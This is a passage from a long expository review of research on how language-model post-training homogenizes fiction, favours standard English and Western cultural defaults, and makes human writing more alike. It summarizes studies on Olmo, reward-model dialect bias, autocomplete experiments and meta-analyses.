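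These are small models, and the study used only ten writing prompts and had no human ratings of the stories in its main test. Each pair also came from two different stages of training, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge chose a story because it was predictable or because it came from a more fully trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this with pairs from a single model, but several of the less predictable stories were incoherent. In a blind reading of eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story six times, so a judge that picks the more predictable story isn't always wrong.

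The writing changed clearly, unlike the judging. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs.

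## Where fiction loses its variety during training

Nik Khah and Bahreini's result does not fit the usual account, in which RLHF is the stage that makes models repetitive. A major source of that account is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They compared two versions of Meta's base model LLaMA 7B trained to summarize Reddit posts, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and the other with SFT followed by RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF version's summaries, but when that version summarized the same post 16 times, the summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT version's.

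Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without any further training, simply to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT version. Across different posts, these picks were at least as varied as the SFT version's ordinary summaries, while the RLHF version's were slightly less varied. So the reward model's taste does not fully explain the drop, and part of it came from training against that taste. (Picking the best of 16 is also a much milder use of a reward than RLHF.)

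When the team then raised the weight of the KL penalty, variety fell further. The formula for the optimum is therefore a poor guide to this training run, since it predicts that a higher weight would keep the model closer to its varied starting point.

None of this evidence came from fiction. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF on general instructions, and they suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. Only later studies of stories, which had access to every stage of a model's training, showed where the losses occur.

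### Three training routes from one base model

The developer of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues used these copies to follow the 7-billion-parameter model along three routes, measuring the variety of its answers on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories:

- Think, which reasons at length before it answers, went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) followed.
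- Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. AI2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, using the embedding-based measure and averaging over the 15 tasks.

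| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost their variety at different stages. By the time Think reached DPO, it had little variety left, while Instruct still had a good deal. This suggests that the training data matter as well as the training method, because a model that imitates two teachers can't be much more varied than they are.

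AI2 started Instruct from the copy of Think that had finished SFT and had already lost 62%. The broader examples then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This is encouraging because it shows that more varied examples can partly undo a collapse, but the 38% for Instruct does not show how much it would have lost if it had started from the base model.

Both routes also left the models with nearly the same amount of variety. In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply the models lost variety, but not how much remained. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the composition of the data determines the collapse.

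The trade-off was sharpest for stories. On prompts from a Reddit writing forum, the base model's 16 stories per prompt contained an effective 6.9 distinct types, the highest of any task. Think and Instruct both ended at about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

That win rate is limited evidence of better writing. A base model has not learned to answer requests, so its stories are easy to beat. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also been through post-training and may favor the kind of stories tuned models write. The experiment included no stories by people, so it does not show whether 16 human writers would produce more than 2.6 types.

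RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model. Its rewards did not cover creative writing, and outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions at the optimum, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to fiction. A reward that scored stories could narrow them as much as DPO narrowed Instruct's answers.

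Reasoning before writing explains little of Think's loss of variety. Making Think write without reasoning raised the average distance between its stories by 0.046, while that distance had fallen by about 0.34 from the base model to Think. The reasoning may impose a few story templates, but most of the narrowing comes from what the model has learned to write.

The teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had also been through post-training, so a model that imitates them can pick up whatever their developers' rewards favored. Olmo's fiction can therefore reflect a standard that no one at AI2 chose.

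### Away from professionally edited fiction

A fall in variety does not reveal which kind of writing a model has moved towards. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tested this with three collections of human stories:

- 3,023 stories that The New Yorker published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories that 28 recruited writers produced from prompts in guided workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish

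They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest. These were the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They compared these continuations with the original ending.

Li and colleagues studied theme by computing an embedding for every sentence and measuring the distance from each sentence to the next. People tend to dwell on a subject for a while and then move on abruptly, so the distances are uneven. They measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the distances by the average distance. For emotion, a program gave each sentence one label, such as conflict, curiosity or neutral. For style, they used an embedding that reflects how a text is written more than what it is about.

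These are the results for the New Yorker stories:

| Measure | Original endings | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Spread of styles (original endings = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the original endings' style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

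The final model changed subject in slightly larger steps on average than the human writers did, but its steps were much more regular. Emotion went from excessive in the base model to muted in the final one, and the range of styles shrank from six times that of the original endings to about half that of the originals.

SFT and DPO accounted for nearly all the changes in theme and style, and RLVR for very little, which broadly matches the Instruct route in the smaller Olmo. The model's five endings to the same story also became more alike, with their spread falling to about 40% of the base model's. A single model's natural tendency to vary less than many authors would not explain this drop.

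The human collections differed considerably. Conflict, surprise or curiosity appeared in 41% of sentences in The New Yorker, compared with 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% on StoryStar. The workshop and StoryStar collections were similar in style, while The New Yorker was very different from both.

The final model wrote in almost the same way whichever collection it was continuing. The gap between the most and least emotional collections shrank from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3, and the largest distance in style between any two from 0.61 to 0.01. This shared style was closer to the workshop and StoryStar stories than to The New Yorker, so the New Yorker continuations changed the most. Their share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell by about 21 points, compared with 7 for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar.

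During training, Olmo's endings moved towards what Li and colleagues describe as a third kind of writing, with neither the base model's sprawl nor an editor's discipline. If a literary canon had shaped the training, the endings should have moved towards professionally edited fiction, so a canon is an unlikely explanation for the narrowing of Olmo's fiction. It is still unclear what would happen if a developer trained a model on a reward built from MFA writers' edits.

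### Could this be good editing?

Li and colleagues consider a more favorable interpretation, that post-training may simply have disciplined the base model, which clearly overdid emotion. Editors also cut excess emotion, smooth out erratic jumps and make a writer's style more consistent.

They reply that the final model overshot the human level of emotion and ended further from it than the base model had been. They add that The New Yorker is itself professionally edited, and that the model moved away from it more than from the other collections.

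Their own figures support only half of the reply about emotion. The model overshot the human levels, but it did not end up further from them in percentage points. Conflict went from 27 points above the human level to 12.5 below, surprise and curiosity from 12 above to 8 below, and neutral sentences from 16 below to 16 above.

Results for three other model families weaken this reply further. Li and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of each on the New Yorker stories, where the human share of conflict, surprise and curiosity is 41%. The models' share fell from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma 3 12B. All three ended closer to the magazine's level than they began, a change that a good editor might have wanted.

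The reply about The New Yorker is stronger, but it depends mainly on the results for Olmo's style. Olmo's distance from the magazine's style doubled during post-training, and its spread of styles fell well below the human level. Part of the doubling is less meaningful than it looks, because the base model's styles were so spread out that some were bound to overlap with The New Yorker's. Even so, an editor bringing stories closer to the magazine's style would have reduced both the spread and the distance. In the other three model families, style narrowed less consistently.

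Li and colleagues did not ask readers what they thought of the endings and make no claim about quality. A reader might well prefer a calmer, more regular story. The programs that measured emotion and style were trained mostly on web prose, which could exaggerate the distance to literary writing. The tuned versions were also instructed to continue the story, while the base model received only the story, so some of the change between the base model and SFT may come from the prompt.

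### Elias and the lighthouse

Measurements at each stage show when a model's stories become more alike, but not where a particular habit comes from. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace one habit to the training data. They gave four models simple requests that named no subject, such as "Write a story," and collected 5,000 stories from each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and AI2's Olmo 7B Thinking.

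Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (including keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and one place, the lighthouse, which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models share these words but use them differently. The table shows how often four of them appeared per million words, alongside their rates in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

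| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Olmo | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

Three models each use a different character name most often, and Claude rarely uses any of the three. Gemini's most common name is Elias and GPT's is Mara, but lighthouses are common in stories from both.

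Amateur fiction does not explain why lighthouses are so common in the models' stories either. Only 235 of the 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum mentioned one. However, those writers were responding to specific prompts, which left them less room for a lighthouse than the models had.

Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data only for Olmo. The name Elara appeared about once per million words in the fiction used to train Olmo before post-training, and 108 times per million in the post-training stories. It is still about 60 times more common in the stories Olmo writes. "Lighthouse" appeared 10 times per million words in the post-training stories, about 190 times less often than in Olmo's own. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media.

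The words were more common in the later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This makes the later stages a plausible source of the habit but doesn't establish that they caused it, because the SFT data had so many more stories that it still contained about two thirds of those with one of the words.

The evidence from DPO is also incomplete, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If Elias is just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs don't train the model to favor Elias. Counting both sides would show whether this is the case, and retraining Olmo without the 3,053 stories would test more directly whether they cause the pattern.

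Frequency alone, then, cannot explain why these stories dominate, but sharpening could. Suppose a model put at least one of the 11 words into 3.9% of its stories before preference training, the same share as in Olmo's post-training data. Annotators would need to prefer such stories only 63% of the time to raise that share to 88%, according to the formula for the optimum with β = 0.1. A weak preference would therefore be enough to make a rare kind of story dominate, though this calculation treats all stories with these words as equally good, and nobody has measured the preference.

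It is harder to say why annotators or reward models would have such a preference. Typicality bias does not obviously explain the names, since they are rare in the text from which base models learn what is familiar. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaving a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper as one of the safest options. They leave this idea for others to test.

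The bare requests may make the habit look stronger than it is in everyday use. A user who asks for a story about a divorce in Lagos is unlikely to get one with a lighthouse in it. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts and larger models, but their figures come from small models and requests of three or four words. A fairer comparison with the training data would use only training stories that answered equally bare requests, where lighthouses may be more common.

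### Do different developers' models write alike?

Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers give similar answers to many kinds of request, and the shared lighthouses are a striking example. In one test, they pooled 1,250 answers to the same request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models.

Schaeffer and colleagues compare that number with two extremes. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had a completely distinct style, and from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

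Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled 2,150 of the original answers to the request for a metaphor about time, from 43 models with public weights. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, compared with 80.5% of answers from newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. The metaphor therefore remained common across different models and developers, although the two requests were worded slightly differently. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

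*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared language models with people, which neither team had done, using three standard tests of creativity. In one, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they begin with a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the last. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett gave the tests to 102 people and 22 models. For the main comparison, they kept only seven models, each from a different developer.

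The table shows how original the average answer was and how much answers varied between people or between models. Higher numbers mean more originality or more variety.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

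The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more alike than people's answers were, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations depending on the test. A single user could not notice this, because each answer looks inventive unless it is compared with what the other models wrote.

Choosing models from different developers hardly increased variety. On the test of unusual uses, five of Meta's Llama models scored 0.441 for variety, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. The difference was not statistically significant.

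Part of the gap in variety between models and people comes from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers to the test of unusual uses, variety was 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the size of the original. Some of their participants, recruited online, might also have used a chatbot. But people in earlier studies, who took the tests in person before chatbots became common, gave roughly equally varied answers. The main weakness of these tests as evidence about fiction is that they produce lists of words and phrases, not stories.

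It is unclear why models from different developers converge. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared sources of data or training on other models' output, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check. Olmo 3 is an exception, and its SFT examples came largely from other developers' models. If many developers train this way, one model's habits could spread to others even if the developers' annotators had different tastes.

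### A large vocabulary that models seldom use

Poems show in more detail what the models share and what they don't. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had language models turn each combination into requests. They collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 models with public weights. The paper dates from October 2026, but the models came out in 2024 and 2025.

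The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, whatever the subject. Other patterns were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. A single measure of similarity might therefore overstate how much the models resemble one another.

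The two Olmo models repeated fewer words from poem to poem than any of the other models. By this measure, at least, Olmo is not unusually repetitive, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the results of the studies of its fiction.

Every model also had a much larger vocabulary than it normally used. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes in each model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the most common 1% tends to make up a larger share of a bigger collection. The published poems are also professional work, so they set a high standard for variety.

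Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness rather than inability, because rare words and rhymes do appear without special prompting. According to the evidence so far, users can get more of them by asking, but only to a limited extent.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using ordinary wording and several versions that encouraged originality. One of the strongest versions told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Among answers with a recognizable central idea, the share built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

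Wenger and Kenett got a similar result on the test of unusual uses. When they told models to give bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the variety among models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the 0.738 for people. Telling models to give bland and soulless answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from changing the prompt at all. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts for creative ideas, also found that prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but that different developers' models still drew on the same range of ideas, mostly digital and technological inventions.

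## Standard English and Western defaults: tests with dialect and with Indian writers

Chatbots also default to standard edited English, the variety that schools teach, publishers print and offices expect. It works much like a professional canon, although several professions share it. Other varieties have their own rules. In African American Language, also called African American English, a speaker can say "the budget been canceled" where a copy editor would want "has been". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) examines how AI systems spread what the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green called the "myth of the standard language", the belief that one variety is inherently superior or more correct.

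A reward can encode this norm without anyone intending it, because annotators who prefer polished answers will tend to choose ones in standard English.

### Do reward models penalize African American Language?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used two rule-based programs to translate these texts from White Mainstream English into African American Language. One program changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation. Each text and its translation have the same content, so a difference in their scores should come from the dialect. The museum test of the photography predictor lacked this control.

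The team ran three tests on the translated texts:

- Agreement with human preferences: when the prompt and both answers were in African American Language, all 17 reward models picked the better answer less often. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 of the models.
- Scores: all 17 gave an answer a higher average score in mainstream English than in African American Language, with a Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03.
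- Steering: when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 still scored the mainstream answer higher, with a d of 0.34 to 0.85. Tuning on these rewards would push a model to answer such users in mainstream English.

The drop in agreement can affect safety as well as style. When one prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, a reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English but below it in the translated version.

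However, the translated texts often look unnatural. In earlier tests, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of the pronunciation program's output at only 3.01 out of 5. One translated answer contains the phrase "deh owner of deh device", which a reward model might mark down as bad spelling. Adding a similar number of random misspellings to mainstream texts would help show whether the model is penalizing the dialect or just the spelling.

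Mire and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream rewrites. Six of the models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the originals higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers. The evidence that reward models penalize dialect is therefore strong for chatbot answers converted into dialect by rules, but much weaker for dialect as people write it.

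In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the user's question while keeping the answer the same. Eight scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with the standard version of the question for algorithm problems and with the dialect version for logic and planning. These results are evidence against a uniform penalty for dialect, but they don't contradict the steering result, which concerns the dialect of the answer.

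Developers usually collect preference data through side-by-side comparisons, which could worsen dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had language models rate tweets in the two varieties on 12 traits, and found more bias when the models saw both versions together. The study did not test human annotators or reward models.

### Which stage of training makes replies standard

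A reward model may disfavor a dialect because annotators disliked it or because it is unfamiliar. Mire and colleagues found very little African American Language in the public preference datasets they checked. The dialect is also harder for base models to predict. In Yang's tests, nine base models gave each token of a text in the dialect only about 57% of the probability, on average, that they gave tokens of the standard version. If annotators favor typical text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a reward model could penalize the dialect even though no annotator rejected an answer written in it.

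In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten series of open models through each stage of post-training. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in several other varieties, then measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. On their scale, 0 means a model replies in the same English whichever variety the user writes in, and 1 means its replies differ as much as the requests do.

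The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 scored 0.17 for matching British spelling as a base model, 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 0.06 after direct preference optimization (DPO). For African American Language, it scored 0.02 as a base model and close to 0 after SFT. Post-training made replies more standard in both cases, but the base model had hardly matched African American Language.

Training can treat varieties of English unequally even when the resulting replies look equally standard. Kou and colleagues compared pairs of replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety and one not, to see which DPO had made more probable. In all ten series, DPO favored matching British or Australian spelling over matching African American Language or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The difference was about 2% per token, which would compound to a factor of about seven over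 100 tokens.

This result holds in all ten series only after an adjustment for how probable each reply already was. The analysis planned in advance gave a clear result in just two. The test also compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the kind of feature may matter more than its prestige. The result did not require many judgments about dialect, since fewer than 1% of the prompts in the two preference datasets checked contained recognizable dialect.

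### "Make this text more professional"

Some users explicitly ask AI to make their writing more professional. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, about two thirds of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. One instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct. In the paper's opening example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

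Under this instruction, the models removed 71.5% of expressions that mark politeness or social position, such as "kindly" and "Respected sir", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. The loss of politeness matters more because these expressions show how the writer sees their relationship with the reader. In an office where rank matters, "Hello" does not convey the same respect as "Respected sir".

Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the paper's measure of erasure by only 29%. But no speakers of these varieties judged the rewrites, so the study does not show how many would have wanted the lost expressions back.

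The standard is often American. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested a program that classifies academic abstracts by the writer's language background. After language models rewrote the oldest abstracts, the program correctly labeled as few as 11% of those in British English. It correctly labeled more of the American ones than before because it applied the American label more often. British English is prestigious, so low status cannot be the only reason a variety disappears.

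### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied what people write with a model's help, whereas the tests above examined models or their output. The study randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in that country since birth, to write with or without AI suggestions.

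Everyone wrote four short texts in English. There was one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever people in the groups with suggestions paused, they saw up to ten words of gray text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab. For Indian participants, the first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

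| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, Indian participants | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time per text, American participants | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts whose author's country a program identified correctly | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The suggestions made texts more alike within each country by a similar amount, and increased similarity between the countries somewhat more. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country with unaided texts from the other. Indian texts moved towards unaided American ones (Cohen's d = 0.22) more than American texts moved towards unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). Since both groups moved, some of the convergence is towards the model's own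 style rather than American writing.

The gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is also uncertain. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, which produced 2,784 pairs from 53 people writing without suggestions. Their significance tests treat these overlapping pairs as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The writers weren't asked about food or festivals in the emails, but the program was still much worse at telling the two countries apart when writers had used suggestions. Style therefore probably changed as well as subject matter, although there were only 118 emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

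The paper's finding that Americans gained more efficiency holds only per accepted suggestion. Indian participants saved slightly more time overall (35% against 30%), though the difference was not statistically significant. They accepted a larger share of suggestions (25% against 19%) and changed at least one accepted suggestion in more of their texts. Each suggestion therefore seems to have been less useful to them.

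Cultural detail can disappear when people write with suggestions. Describing the Hindu festival of Diwali, one person writing without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the text with gifts, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Someone writing without suggestions described Malabar-style biryani, a rice dish, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while someone using them praised its "rich flavors and spices". These texts illustrate the change but don't measure it, because different people wrote them.

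The experiment tested a finished assistant, so it does not show why GPT-4o suggested pizza and Christmas. A reward might have favored them, they might be common in the training data, or the use of English might have prompted American answers. The model offered Indian suggestions once the preceding text gave an Indian context, so it could produce them but did not do so by default. Repeating the experiment in Hindi as well as English, on an open model before and after post-training, would help separate these causes.

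### Local stories and a shared plot

In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jill Walker Rettberg, who lives in Norway, describes what a country could lose if models favored American stories. Her example is *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a Norwegian children's book by Thorbjørn Egner about three thieves who steal food because they are hungry. After their arrest, a kind police officer and the townspeople reform them, and the thieves save the town from a fire. Rettberg connects the story to Norway's preference for rehabilitation over punishment and contrasts it with Disney films that punish the villain. Her example explains why a plot can matter to a culture, but it is not evidence that chatbots are displacing Egner's story.

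She and Hermann Wigers later had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) reports that almost all of them had the same plot, in which someone resolves a minor conflict in a small community by reconnecting with tradition. This is not a typical Hollywood plot, so models can make the world's stories more alike without making them American. A test that looks only for Western content would miss this.

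Those prompts were in English and named only a nationality. Rathore asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Some prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. On average, the 54 outputs were closer to authentic texts from their own tradition than to those from the other two, but each model's outputs for different traditions also resembled one another, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66. The paper gives no matching figures for the authentic texts, so it is hard to say whether these similarities are high.

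Prompts in Indian languages produced stories that were less similar to the authentic texts, with similarity falling from 0.67 to 0.39 for the Bengali tales. But the authentic texts were English translations, and the program that measured similarity was trained mainly on English. Rathore acknowledges that this could have exaggerated the drop.

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, avoided this problem by having 108 annotators from 71 regions of India judge stories about cultures they knew. Six models wrote the 540 stories, in English and Indian languages. The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and found more misrepresentations in the Indian-language stories than in the English ones. These included factual errors, clichés and unlikely events. In an earlier part of the study, for example, a participant objected to a story in which khakhra, a ready-to-eat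 snack from Gujarat, was served as a freshly cooked breakfast.

When Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into questions, the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. So the models could often give the relevant facts when asked but did not use them when writing a story, much as GPT-4o could suggest Indian foods but began with pizza. The study measured only accuracy, so it would not show whether error-free stories all shared one plot.

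### When users want standard English

A developer could reply that most people want a standard default, especially at work. Someone applying for a job in New York may ask for a "professional" letter because employers discriminate against dialect. Writers of African American Language may want this as much as anyone.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in seven situations. Many preferred mainstream English in formal situations, such as email, and were more interested in African American Language for casual ones. Across the situations, the most popular answers were that the model should always use mainstream English or let the user switch. Respondents were more accepting of a model that adapted automatically to the user's dialect in text messages than in other situations.

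These answers support standard English as the default for work, but they also show that many people want a choice, which they have only if they can change the default. Some models allow this. When Kou and colleagues asked Olmo 2 to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American Language at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. In a second part of Sandoval and colleagues' study, participants judged dialect text from three models to be as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, and did not find it mocking. For this dialect, then, post-training has narrowed what models write by default much more than it has reduced their ability to write in the dialect when asked.

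Letting people request another style is less useful when they don't know they can or have nowhere to ask. Email autocomplete usually has no place to make such a request, and writers may not notice what its suggestions have replaced. Automatically matching a user's dialect is also risky, because a model that guesses the dialect can stereotype the user.

Users also have less choice about which variety of English to use if a model serves them worse in their own. Yang found that models were about 3 percentage points less accurate on reasoning problems in African American Language. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that such gaps give people a practical reason to switch to standard English before they ask a question. A developer who then looked at the requests could mistake that switch for a preference for standard English.

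## Do people who use these models write more alike?

A model's narrow default would matter less if people freely reworked its output. The experiment with Indian and American writers suggests they don't rework it enough, since autocomplete made texts more alike within and between the two countries. Experiments with story ideas and brainstorming mostly show the same effect, although it is small on average. It is harder to tell whether writing outside experiments has become more uniform, and harder still to trace any change to the rewards used in training.

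### Better stories that resemble one another

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One group had no AI, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and the third up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers could not copy and paste it. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI.

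Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those by writers without AI. The usefulness score combined how well a story suited its audience, whether it could become a book and how likely a publisher would be to develop it. Doshi and Hauser write that access to AI "professionalizes" the stories. But the raters were ordinary readers, not publishers. In the imitation experiment, lay readers also liked machine prose that MFA-trained writers rejected.

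The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on the creativity test that Wenger and Kenett also used, in which people list unrelated words. With up to five ideas, these writers' stories scored 10.7% higher for novelty and as much as 26.6% higher for writing quality. The writers who did best on the test gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group from 0 to 100 by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of the other stories. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers had one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they had up to five. Scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

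Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but stories become less varied as more writers do so. That gain depends on readers judging each story by itself. Each rater read six stories drawn at random from all three groups, so no one read a large number of AI-assisted stories. If readers grow tired of similar stories, the gain could shrink as more writers use AI.

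The experiment did not test ordinary use. GPT-4 produced all the ideas for a given setting from one fixed prompt, and writers could not discuss them with the model. A longer story would also give a writer more room to depart from the original idea.

### The average effect across 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), found that AI made people's work more alike, with an average effect of d = 0.33. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would resemble its peers more than a randomly chosen unaided work would resemble its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Publication bias, the tendency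 of journals to favor positive results, did not explain the effect.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem leaves less room for different answers, and people may rely more on the model's suggestions. The analysis found no clear differences among open-ended exercises, writing and visual art.

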